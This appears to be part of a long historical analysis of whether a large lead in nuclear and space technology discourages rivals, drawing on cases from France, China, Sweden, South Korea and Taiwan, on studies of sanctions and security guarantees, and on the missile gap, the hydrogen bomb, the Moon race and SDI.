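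Li attributes France's success to self-reliance, in an article that is part of a Chinese state research project on the "road to self-reliance" in technology. France did rely on itself for the ore and much of the bomb design, but the heavy water for its first reactors came from Norway, and the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt had learned to extract plutonium while working on the wartime project in Canada. The American embargo made France find substitutes, but it came too late to stop France from getting the basic knowledge.

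### China

China had the best reason to fear American bombs. The United States hinted at using them during the Korean War, when Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other, and again during the Taiwan crisis that began in September 1954. According to a review published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, the historian Appu Soman holds that China was the only non-nuclear state against which American nuclear threats played more than a marginal role.

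Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955. The blog post *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the decision to American threats, which is the usual view. According to Kulacki (2020), in *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*, Eisenhower's public threat of nuclear strikes came in March 1955, so it can't have caused the decision, though earlier threats could have. Chansoria (2013), writing in an Indian military journal, agrees that China's leaders acted under duress, but thinks the beliefs they brought to power in 1949 might have led to the same decision without any crises. China was a large state with a hostile superpower off its coast, and Stalin had wanted a bomb in a similar position without any explicit threat.

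American officials believed that their threats had at least restrained China over Taiwan. But a study for RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, used Chinese and Soviet documents and found that the threats weren't needed to prevent escalation and didn't deter China's leaders from pursuing their aims. The threats gave Mao a strong reason to want a bomb and, if the study is right, achieved little for the United States.

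China also had help from a state that was ahead of it, the Soviet Union. According to Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction*, Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China with nuclear energy because he needed Mao's support in a struggle over the Soviet leadership, and he later promised China a model bomb. In August 1958 Mao shelled islands held by Taiwan, which alarmed Moscow. Khrushchev withdrew the promise in June 1959, and by August 1960 he had recalled every Soviet specialist from the weapons programme.

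The Soviet Union withdrew its help during a famine that killed tens of millions of people in China, and in 1961 China's leaders argued over whether they could afford to continue. They continued, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Guidelines of July 1958 had already given the programme priority over other construction projects. Shen and Xia judge that the Soviet withdrawal was a serious setback but came much too late to stop the programme, for which Soviet aid had laid the foundation. Publishers Weekly's review of the standard history, *China Builds the Bomb*, says that the Chinese did most of the work alone. Both statements can be true, because Soviet experts helped to build the expensive early plant, then left the Chinese to finish it and design the weapon.

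When China tested its first bomb in 1964, the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons. No state has ever had a larger lead over a rival that was building its first one. Kennedy's government had considered attacking China's nuclear plants and had sounded out Khrushchev about acting together, but he showed no interest. Mao, like Stalin, thought a few bombs were worth having however many the Americans had.

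### Sweden

The American lead didn't threaten Sweden, because it wanted a bomb to use against a Soviet invasion. Sweden was a rich, neutral country with good engineers and its own uranium in shale deposits. Within days of Hiroshima, the head of the armed forces asked the defence research institute to find out what it could about the new weapon. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop atomic energy. The company favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, which could supply both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

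Sweden's supreme commander called publicly for nuclear weapons in 1954, and military planners later had about 100 small ones in mind, for use against invasion fleets and the ports they sailed from. The governing Social Democrats were split. The party's women's federation came out against a bomb in 1956, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had leaned towards building one, postponed the decision. In 1958 parliament allowed research into protection against nuclear weapons but not into designing one, though in practice much of the research served both purposes. Sweden kept its options open for another decade, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell this policy from a slow weapons programme.

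Sweden's case for a bomb weakened during that decade. A bomb would have taken money from conventional forces, and the air force, an early supporter, also needed new aircraft. The United States offered its enriched uranium for power stations on condition that buyers used it only for peaceful purposes. Reactors that ran on this fuel were a better commercial prospect than the Swedish type, so Sweden lost its civilian reason for producing plutonium. American officials also let it be known that they didn't want a Swedish bomb.

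Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 1968. The treaty commits states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Sweden had wound down its remaining weapons-related research by 1972.

Sweden ended its bomb programme mainly because of cost and domestic politics, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty made that decision permanent. Sweden had no security guarantee, but many of its planners assumed that the United States would have to come to its aid to keep the Soviet Union from taking Scandinavia. That assumption made it easier to go without a bomb. The American arsenal mattered as protection, and there is little sign that Swedes gave up because they couldn't match it.

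### South Korea

South Korea began secret work on a bomb under President Park Chung-hee when it started to doubt American protection. The United States had guaranteed its defence in a 1953 treaty and kept tens of thousands of soldiers there. But in 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 men. Park arranged to buy a Canadian reactor and a French reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

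American officials took notice of South Korea's programme after India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. During 1975 they warned Park's government that South Korea could lose the loans for its next nuclear power station and damage the alliance if it went ahead with the French plant. They also put pressure on France and Canada. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the French contract in January 1976.

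Park's interest revived when President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops. Carter suspended the plan in 1979, and Park was assassinated that October. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, badly needed American recognition and closed down what was left of the programme in the early 1980s.

South Korea started its bomb programme because it doubted American protection, and ended it under the threat of losing that protection. The American technical lead can't explain either decision, because it was just as large in 1971, when President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb, as in 1976, when he gave up the means of making one.

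### Taiwan

Taiwan started its programme in response to China's test. In 1967 its defence ministry drew up a plan for a heavy-water reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. The government didn't adopt the full plan, but it bought a research reactor from Canada and started work on reprocessing. The reactor began running in 1973. The United States protested in 1976, and that September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. Further American demands in 1977 made him shut down the remaining work. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for the fuel in its power stations.

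The United States then gave up some of its leverage over Taiwan by recognising the government in Beijing in January 1979 and letting its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later, though it continued to sell Taiwan weapons. Taiwanese scientists resumed secret work during the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence of the work. The American government then insisted that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan did.

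A threat to cut off supplies therefore stopped Taiwan twice, the second time without a defence treaty. This approach also depended on good information. The CIA had an informant near the top of the Taiwanese programme, whereas in the 1940s it had no agents on Soviet soil until the American nuclear monopoly was almost over.

### Other states that held back

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), writes that Japan, Australia and India also moved towards a bomb after China's test. He thinks American efforts were important in stopping Japan, Australia and Taiwan. Those efforts failed with India. "Moved towards" covers a wide range of activity, and few of the states below got as far as South Korea.

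| State | How far it went | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Sought access to nuclear weapons, but had no large weapons programme | American pressure; signed the NPT in 1969 |
| Japan | Secret studies in the late 1960s | An American guarantee, cost and public opposition |
| Australia | Studies, and plans for a reactor that could have made plutonium | Cost and changes of government; ratified the NPT in 1973 |
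| Argentina and Brazil | Secret enrichment work | Civilian governments, which agreed to inspect each other in 1991 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Fewer threats on its borders and the approaching end of apartheid; dismantled them by 1991 |
| Libya | Imported enrichment equipment | Sanctions, and a bargain with the United States and Britain in 2003 |

South Africa is the only state to have built its own bombs and then given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and returned them to Russia after American persuasion. In a review of non-proliferation policy, Bell et al. (2023) count this persuasion among the policy's successes.

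### Does a bigger arsenal put others off?

Case histories can mislead, because a writer can nearly always find a reason that fits the outcome, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries and years. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the effect of the American arsenal most directly. He looked for a relationship between its size in each year from 1945 to 2011 and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. He also examined whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help and how they voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council.

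He found no relationship with any of these outcomes, even when he measured the arsenal in other ways or used only part of the data. Once he accounted for states' security, economics and politics, little was left for the arsenal to explain. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) had already found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

Kroenig was arguing against people, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, who say that the United States must cut its arsenal to persuade other states not to build one. The Center replies that the NPT rests on a bargain in which the nuclear powers disarm, and that cuts help keep the treaty legitimate. But Kroenig's result also counts against dissuasion. If a large American arsenal convinced other states that competing was pointless, fewer of them should have tried to build the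 bomb when that arsenal was largest.

It is hard to separate the effect of the American arsenal from that of other changes in Kroenig's data. Every country faces the same arsenal in any given year, so although he can observe many countries, he has only 67 years of arsenal sizes to compare. Much else changed over those years, including the introduction of the NPT and the end of the Cold War. The size of the arsenal is also a poor measure of a lead, since a state with no bombs probably doesn't care whether the United States has 10,000 or 30,000. The change that might have mattered most, from no American bombs to a few, happened only once, so little can be learned about its effect from statistics.

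### Sanctions and the cases nobody sees

Until the 1970s the United States had no settled policy of punishing states that sought the bomb. Congress then passed laws that cut off aid to them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) tests the effect of such sanctions using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

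Since the late 1970s, sanctions haven't halted nuclear programmes that were already under way. Miller argues that this is because governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start. Those that depend on the United States for trade, arms or protection decide not to, and only isolated governments with little to lose go ahead. Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Eight depend on the United States and drop the idea when Congress threatens sanctions. The other two start programmes and carry on after the United States imposes sanctions. A count of imposed sanctions would show two failures and leave out the eight governments that the threat stopped.

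Data from Nicholas Miller of Brown University fit this account. After the policy changed, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to start a programme. Miller reports that nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he adds that a credible threat can also stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. Taiwan is his example. His other case study, Pakistan, went on to test bombs in 1998.

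Other explanations also fit the dates. The NPT came into force in 1970, and after India's test the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed to restrict their sales. Both changes would have reduced the number of new programmes in the same period as the American laws. Miller's best evidence against these explanations is that states more dependent on the United States showed more restraint, whereas a treaty or a shortage of equipment should have affected other states as well.

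A threat of sanctions also has to come with a believable promise to lift them. Miller (2019) advises making relief prompt and meaningful once a state agrees to a bargain. A reviewer of his later book, writing for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, points out that President Trump's reversal of the nuclear deal with Iran showed how tempting it is for a president to break a predecessor's commitments.

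### Protection, and the threat to withdraw it

A security guarantee from a nuclear power should reduce a state's need for its own bomb. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) found that states with such a guarantee were less likely than other states to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Their case study of South Korea supports this finding. South Korean interest in a bomb grew when confidence in the Americans fell, and declined when that confidence recovered.

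Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that this account understates the role of coercion. An ally under threat has reason to doubt any promise of protection, and may want a bomb as well as a guarantee. In his study of West German decisions, he found that German leaders persistently doubted American protection and wanted their own nuclear weapons, but gave way because the United States threatened to abandon them if they built any. He concludes that such threats work if the ally needs the protection and believes it will keep it by complying.

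These conditions help to explain why Britain and France went ahead. In 1946 the United States had not yet given Britain a security guarantee that it could threaten to withdraw. France had one but, unlike West Germany, was not on the front line. The United States would have found it difficult to punish France alone, because withdrawing from West Germany would have exposed every other ally in the region as well.

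Debs and Monteiro (2017) study 16 countries in *Nuclear Politics* and argue that a state builds a bomb only if it has both a motive and an opportunity. It has a motive if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally to protect it. It has an opportunity if its own army, or an ally, can deter an enemy from attacking before the bomb is ready, so weak states without protectors can't get one.

The Soviet Union in 1945 fits this theory very well. It felt threatened, had no protector and could deter an attack with its army. The theory also explains how being far behind can stop a state from building the bomb. A weak enough state may give up because the leader or a neighbour would destroy its programme, but this depends more on the state's weakness in conventional forces than on how many bombs the leader has.

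### Few cases, and not a fair sample

Only ten states have ever built a bomb, so the results of all these studies may change if a scholar reclassifies two or three states. Scholars also disagree about when programmes began. Sweden's could have started in 1945, when the military first asked about the bomb, or in the 1950s, when it began to plan for one, and some would say it never had a weapons programme.

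The United States often gave security guarantees to states in danger, which were also the states most likely to want a bomb, and this makes guarantees look less effective than they are. But it also preferred governments that shared its aims, some of which might have held back anyway, and this makes guarantees look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Classifying states simply as protected or unprotected hides important differences in how much they counted on American help. South Korea counts as protected in every year after 1953, yet how hard it pursued the bomb depended on how much Park trusted that protection. Sweden counts as unprotected, although many Swedes expected American help. The statistics are therefore most convincing where the case histories agree with them. The histories of South Korea and Taiwan do support the finding that dependence on the United States made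 states hold back.

### The American lead and American leverage

The United States had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons over every state in this section, but it had much less leverage over Mao than over Park. Leverage, which people often confuse with a lead, is the ability to change another state's decision by offering or withholding something, such as protection, fuel, loans or arms, or by punishing a refusal.

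Britain, France and China had all built their bombs by the mid-1960s, while the American lead was at its greatest. The United States stopped South Korea's weapons programme in 1976 and Taiwan's in 1977 and 1988, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with it in nuclear weapons. It used its leverage more skilfully in these later cases, while its lead over its main rival was disappearing.

Someone who believes in the power of a lead could object that this leverage came from the lead itself. A country without nuclear weapons can't offer its allies nuclear protection. The American lead in enrichment, which dated from the Manhattan Project, also made the United States the main Western supplier of reactor fuel. Without that lead, it could not have offered Sweden cheap uranium or threatened Taiwan's fuel supply. Bell et al. put American material power first among the foundations of US non-proliferation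 policy.

The objection is partly right, since some American leverage depended on being ahead. But much of it came from a large economy and from soldiers stationed abroad. Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952 and could never have forced South Korea to give up a reprocessing plant. The leverage that came from the lead worked only while other states had access to the leader's technology. The McMahon Act ended all nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, so the Americans had none left to withhold when Attlee went ahead with a British bomb. Khrushchev made the same mistake when he recalled his specialists from China, which left him with nothing to threaten Mao with.

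Sharing technology had the opposite effect. After 1958 Britain relied increasingly on American technology, and this dependence kept it from developing missiles of its own. In December 1962 Edward Heath, then a minister, told his colleagues that the Polaris purchase had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States". Quinlan finds no sign that the Americans ever used this dependence to demand help elsewhere, for instance in Vietnam.

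A leader also needs leverage over the states that matter most to it. Miller finds that since the late 1970s only isolated, inward-looking governments have pursued the bomb, and that the United States had little leverage over them. It also had little over the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. The United States would have had just as great a lead over Britain if it had kept the same bombs but had no troops abroad, and that prospect was one of Attlee's reasons for wanting a British bomb.

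## Did the same thing happen in other technology races between great powers?

Stalin responded to the American bomb by speeding up the Soviet programme, and in most later weapons races the side that was behind also kept going. But the Soviet Union gave up its plan to land people on the Moon, and in 1987 it stopped work on a space-based laser weapon. Twice, the United States raced to catch up with a rival it wrongly believed was ahead.

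### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as an attempt to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would use it to make a bomb. The project cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, according to Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

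Germany had already decided against a crash programme. On 4 June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, its best-known nuclear physicist, briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield and Ruhl attribute the decision to Hitler, but by Speer's account, he dropped the idea himself on the physicists' advice and mentioned the subject to Hitler only briefly that month. Germany kept a small reactor project, which never achieved a chain reaction.

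An American lead can't explain this, because the Germans didn't know of one. In June 1942 the United States had not yet run a reactor, and German scientists assumed throughout the war that they were ahead. In 1945 the British interned ten of them in an English country house and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it.

The United States started its atomic bomb project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after that fear had gone. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist there left for that reason. By then the factories were nearly ready, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

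### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was building a large and growing lead in missiles. *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (RealClearHistory, 2021) argues that this "missile gap" set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War.

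The table compares some of the American estimates. The figures for 1960 come from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study the CIA published. Those for September 1961 come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a declassified intelligence estimate.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
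| August 1958 | Joint estimate | Able to have 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 35 by mid-1960 and about 200 by mid-1961 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | A few by mid-1960 and about 50 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

Even 10–25 may have been too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, wrote in his memoir that the 1961 estimate found four Soviet ICBMs, compared with about 40 American ones. The declassified text doesn't give that figure, but its lower bound allows for only a few launchers at the test range and one other site. Bird and Bird say that the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM at a single operational location, and that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

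Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, a claim CIA analysts accepted. The Air Force, which would get more money if the Soviet missile force was large, consistently made the highest estimates. In 1961 it argued, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, that Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive that the Soviet Union must have many missiles. The Soviet Union was bluffing, as Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that spring.

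Analysts found it hard to disprove the missile gap because they had to show that there were no missiles anywhere in a vast country. The U-2 spy plane photographed the test ranges but missed most places where missiles might have been, and President Eisenhower stopped its flights for 16 months to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the country.

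The CIA later played down its own part in a 1968 draft, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*. The draft says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and attributes it to the way Soviet successes in 1957 affected analysts, politicians and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its estimates covered a wide range, and politicians and journalists could pick the most alarming figures.

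Because the United States believed it was behind, it started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union and spent more on science education. When President Kennedy learned in 1961 that the country was ahead, he didn't cut its missile programme to match the small Soviet force. By 1967 the United States had just over 1,000 ICBMs.

### How the Soviet Union reacted to being behind

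The Soviet Union was now behind, and the American deputy defence secretary said so publicly in October 1961. A year later Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Historians usually count his shortage of ICBMs among the reasons. By mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 ICBM launchers, according to a later estimate published by the State Department, and around 1970 it passed the United States in ICBM numbers.

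Public humiliation over the American lead may well have increased the scale of the Soviet build-up, but it didn't start it. American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBM, which was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and to press on with a smaller missile.

### Were the American efforts mistakes?

Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up were both based on a mistake. Capable, well-meaning people thought they were racing a totalitarian rival, but the rival wasn't making an all-out effort, and the main effect was that dangerous weapons were built sooner. They add that without the American bomb project, the Soviet Union could not have stolen its secrets and built a bomb so quickly. They warn against repeating the mistake with AI, where a state could fake progress fairly easily.

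They concede that the scientists, knowing so little about Germany, were right to start in 1942. This weakens the case considerably. No intelligence service could have promised Roosevelt that Germany would not change its mind, and a needless bomb project would do far less harm than letting Hitler have the only bomb. The project was a reasonable precaution, even though it proved unnecessary against Germany.

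The missile case has a different weakness. When American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force to 10–25 launchers, it also judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable, and within three years they had over 200. The Americans had correctly expected a large Soviet force but were wrong about when it would arrive. The American ICBM programme also had top priority from 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the missile gap explains the size and speed of the American build-up better than it explains why the build-up happened at all.

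The argument is stronger about what happened after better information arrived. In late 1944 and again in late 1961, American officials had good evidence that the feared lead didn't exist, yet neither programme slowed. By then, each had a workforce, supporters and other reasons to continue. A government that wants to calm a rival by showing that nobody is ahead may therefore have to do so before the rival's programme is large.

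### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in hydrogen isotopes, and adding fuel makes the explosion larger, with no clear upper limit. After the first Soviet atomic test, the American Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to launch an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it, although it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

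Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They wrote that an American programme "will not prove a deterrent" to the Soviet Union. They thought the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with even if the Soviets built the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to proceed. They expected to be able to detect a test without inspectors, and the committee thought nobody could be sure the weapon worked without a test. In that respect, a pledge would have been easier to check than the Baruch Plan.

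President Truman rejected the advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would continue. Many of his advisers knew little about the existing arsenal. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff in 1949, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had and never asked.

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb was already under way. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist, describes how it began in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). The first reports from spies arrived in 1945, and a small group of theorists started work in June 1946. On 13 March 1948 Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Stalin had a translation by 20 April, and on 10 June the government ordered its bomb laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb. It gave the Physics Institute in Moscow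 48 hours to set up a second group of theorists, which Andrei Sakharov joined.

Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that Soviet leaders took Fuchs's documents as proof of an intensive American effort. In 1948, the Americans were in fact doing only low-priority theoretical work, and the design Fuchs described would not have worked. The Soviet Union was reacting to an American lead that it greatly overestimated, much as the Americans had overestimated the German one.

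The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme sped up after Truman's announcement. A conference at the bomb laboratory in June 1949 had recommended how to organise further work, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until 31 January 1950, the day Truman spoke. In the following weeks the government ordered the production of tritium, a hydrogen isotope that the bomb required, and set 1954 as the target date. The Soviet Union had been busy with its first atomic bomb until August 1949, so some of the speed-up would probably have happened anyway.

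| Test | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First large fusion explosion | November 1952, 10.4 megatons, too bulky to use as a weapon | – |
| "Layer cake" design, with limited power | – | August 1953, 0.4 megatons |
| Two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | 1954 | November 1955, 1.6 megatons |

Holloway doubted that Stalin would have matched American restraint, because of his "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to an Amok Dispatch summary of his book. Sakharov agreed, writing in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. An American pledge would also have contradicted what Stalin thought he knew from Fuchs. But nobody tried such an offer, and Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested any hydrogen weapon.

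Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined how much the United States would have risked by waiting. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right to advise against a crash programme. Truman's decision to go ahead led to a test in 33 months. If the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken just as long, it would have tested in the spring of 1956, about five months after the Soviet two-stage bomb. York thought the American programme would probably have moved faster than that, because a Soviet test would have won it more support. On that reckoning, the United States could have paused without falling far behind, though a pause would have been unlikely to stop Stalin.

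### The Moon race

President Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal because he thought the United States could get there first. On 20 April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, he asked his vice-president for a programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win". The Soviet Union led in human spaceflight, but its lead would help much less with a Moon landing, which required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any it had.

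The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy announced his, and never caught up. The historian Asif Siddiqi attributes the failure to the late start, too little money and feuds between chief designers, who split the work and the funds among competing projects. The N1, the rocket for the landing, had 30 engines in its first stage, and to save money its builders never tested the complete stage on the ground. The N1 failed on all four of its flights between February 1969 and November 1972. In May 1974 a new chief designer, Valentin Glushko, suspended the programme, although two more rockets were nearly ready. The government formally ended it in 1976.

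The Soviet Union's decision to stop work on its N1 moon rocket in 1974 was abandonment in the strict sense. But it came almost five years after Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, so losing the race can't be the whole explanation. The rocket had already failed four times, and anyone deciding whether to continue had to consider the risk of a fifth failure.

The Soviet Union's smaller project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing offers a cleaner test. In December 1968 the American Apollo 8 took three astronauts into lunar orbit. In August 1969 an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 7, flew round the Moon and returned safely, so the equipment finally seemed to work. The Soviet Union never sent a crew and ended the project in 1970. By then the project was more likely to succeed, but it could no longer achieve the first crewed flight round the Moon.

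Soviet planners then looked for other things they could do before the Americans. They landed a robot rover on the Moon in 1970 and launched the first space station in 1971, and some designers wanted to use the N1 rocket for longer stays on the Moon than the Americans had managed. Soviet officials denied until 1989 that they had ever tried to land people on the Moon before the Americans. The United States also lost interest after winning, and has not landed anyone there since December 1972.

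### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", explored lasers and other weapons, some based in space. Some of Reagan's admirers say SDI helped win the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological contest its economy couldn't sustain. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt it played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. If this is right, SDI is the best example of a lead that made a rival concede.

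Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most of the literature on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) has relied on American sources. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers show that the Soviet Union first set out to match SDI, then abandoned that effort for cheaper ways to defeat it.

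The attempt to match SDI began on 15 July 1985, when the Soviet leadership approved two large groups of research projects, one on ground-based defences and the other on space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed it, with no commitment to deploy anything. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and their designers used Reagan's programme to get more money. The list included the Mir space station.

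The showpiece was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, in development since 1976. Its designers still had no suitable laser, so the government ordered them to launch a mock-up. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space, and officials cancelled any onboard experiment that looked like a weapons test. The mock-up took off on 15 May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. All work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September.

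The Soviet defence industry worked out how to get missiles past an American shield. The missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, rotate so that a laser couldn't heat one spot for long, or hide their warheads among decoys. One design gave a missile up to ten separate second stages, so that it became many targets early in its flight. Other projects would attack the shield's satellites. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The leadership approved the plans in mid-1987, but carried out none of the main missile measures because it expected to need them only if arms control failed.

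Podvig concludes that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, which allowed them to sign the December 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. He thinks SDI had delayed agreement. The Soviet Union already wanted cuts in missiles, but at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 it withdrew far-reaching offers when Reagan refused to limit the programme. Podvig finds no evidence that responding to SDI added much to the burden on the Soviet economy, since most projects never got beyond paper research.

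A defender of SDI could reply that the Reykjavik offers show how much Moscow would have given up to stop it. Gorbachev was certainly worried about military spending, and Kataev's papers are better evidence of what the defence industry planned than of what he privately feared. But if SDI had forced him to concede, we would expect him to have accepted cuts to Soviet forces in return for limits on SDI. Podvig finds no sign in the documents that Moscow considered such a trade, and Moscow was prepared to delay reductions until the Americans changed their position.

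SDI helped lead the Soviet Union to stop trying to build an equivalent system, but the Soviet Union kept competing in other ways. In 1990 Soviet engineers twice tested a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defences. Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to newer American defences, and put a descendant of it, Avangard, into service in 2019.

### Dissuasion as American policy

After the Cold War, American officials made discouraging rivals a declared policy. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the George W. Bush administration said that American forces would be "strong enough to dissuade potential adversaries" from a build-up meant to equal or surpass American power. It also said that China was following an "outdated path" in seeking advanced military capabilities.

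China continued to build up its military. Its official defence budget rose from about 170 billion yuan in 2002 to about 1.78 trillion in 2025, more than tenfold before adjusting for inflation. By 2020 the Pentagon counted about 350 ships in the Chinese navy and 293 in the American one. It also estimated that China's nuclear stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. The United States still has far more warheads and aircraft carriers, but China has not concluded that competing is pointless.

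The Gulf War of 1991 had helped to start China's build-up by demonstrating American superiority. The political scientist Taylor Fravel traces China's change of military strategy in 1993 to the war, in which American precision weapons quickly defeated a large Iraqi army. At first China bought submarines and developed missiles that could hit aircraft carriers, rather than trying to match American forces ship for ship. In 2007 it also tested an anti-satellite weapon by destroying one of its own satellites. Like the Soviet answer to SDI, these weapons were a cheaper way to weaken the American lead than building equivalent forces.

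Supporters of dissuasion can point out that China has spent only around 2% of its economic output on its forces, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates. Its budget grew mainly because its economy did, and it might have spent a larger share if the United States had looked easier to catch. The American lead over China was also shrinking, because the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan for much of the period. Both points are fair, but they mean dissuasion depends on the United States staying far ahead of a rival whose economy is growing faster, and no American defence policy can guarantee that.

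### What separates the abandoned programmes?

The Moon race fits the idea that states give up when there is little value in coming second. The second country to fly people round the Moon would have gained some prestige, but no protection. By contrast, the second country to get hydrogen bombs or ICBMs could threaten to retaliate, however many more its rival had.

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in both ICBMs and the Moon race during the same decade, and suffered serious rocket failures in both. On 24 October 1960, one of its new ICBMs exploded on the launch pad, killing the commander of the missile forces and dozens of other people. Test launches resumed just over three months later, and the missile went into service. The N1 Moon rocket failed four times, and although nobody died in flight, the failures helped to end the programme. Failure alone therefore doesn't explain why the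 Soviet Union continued with the missile but gave up on the Moon rocket.

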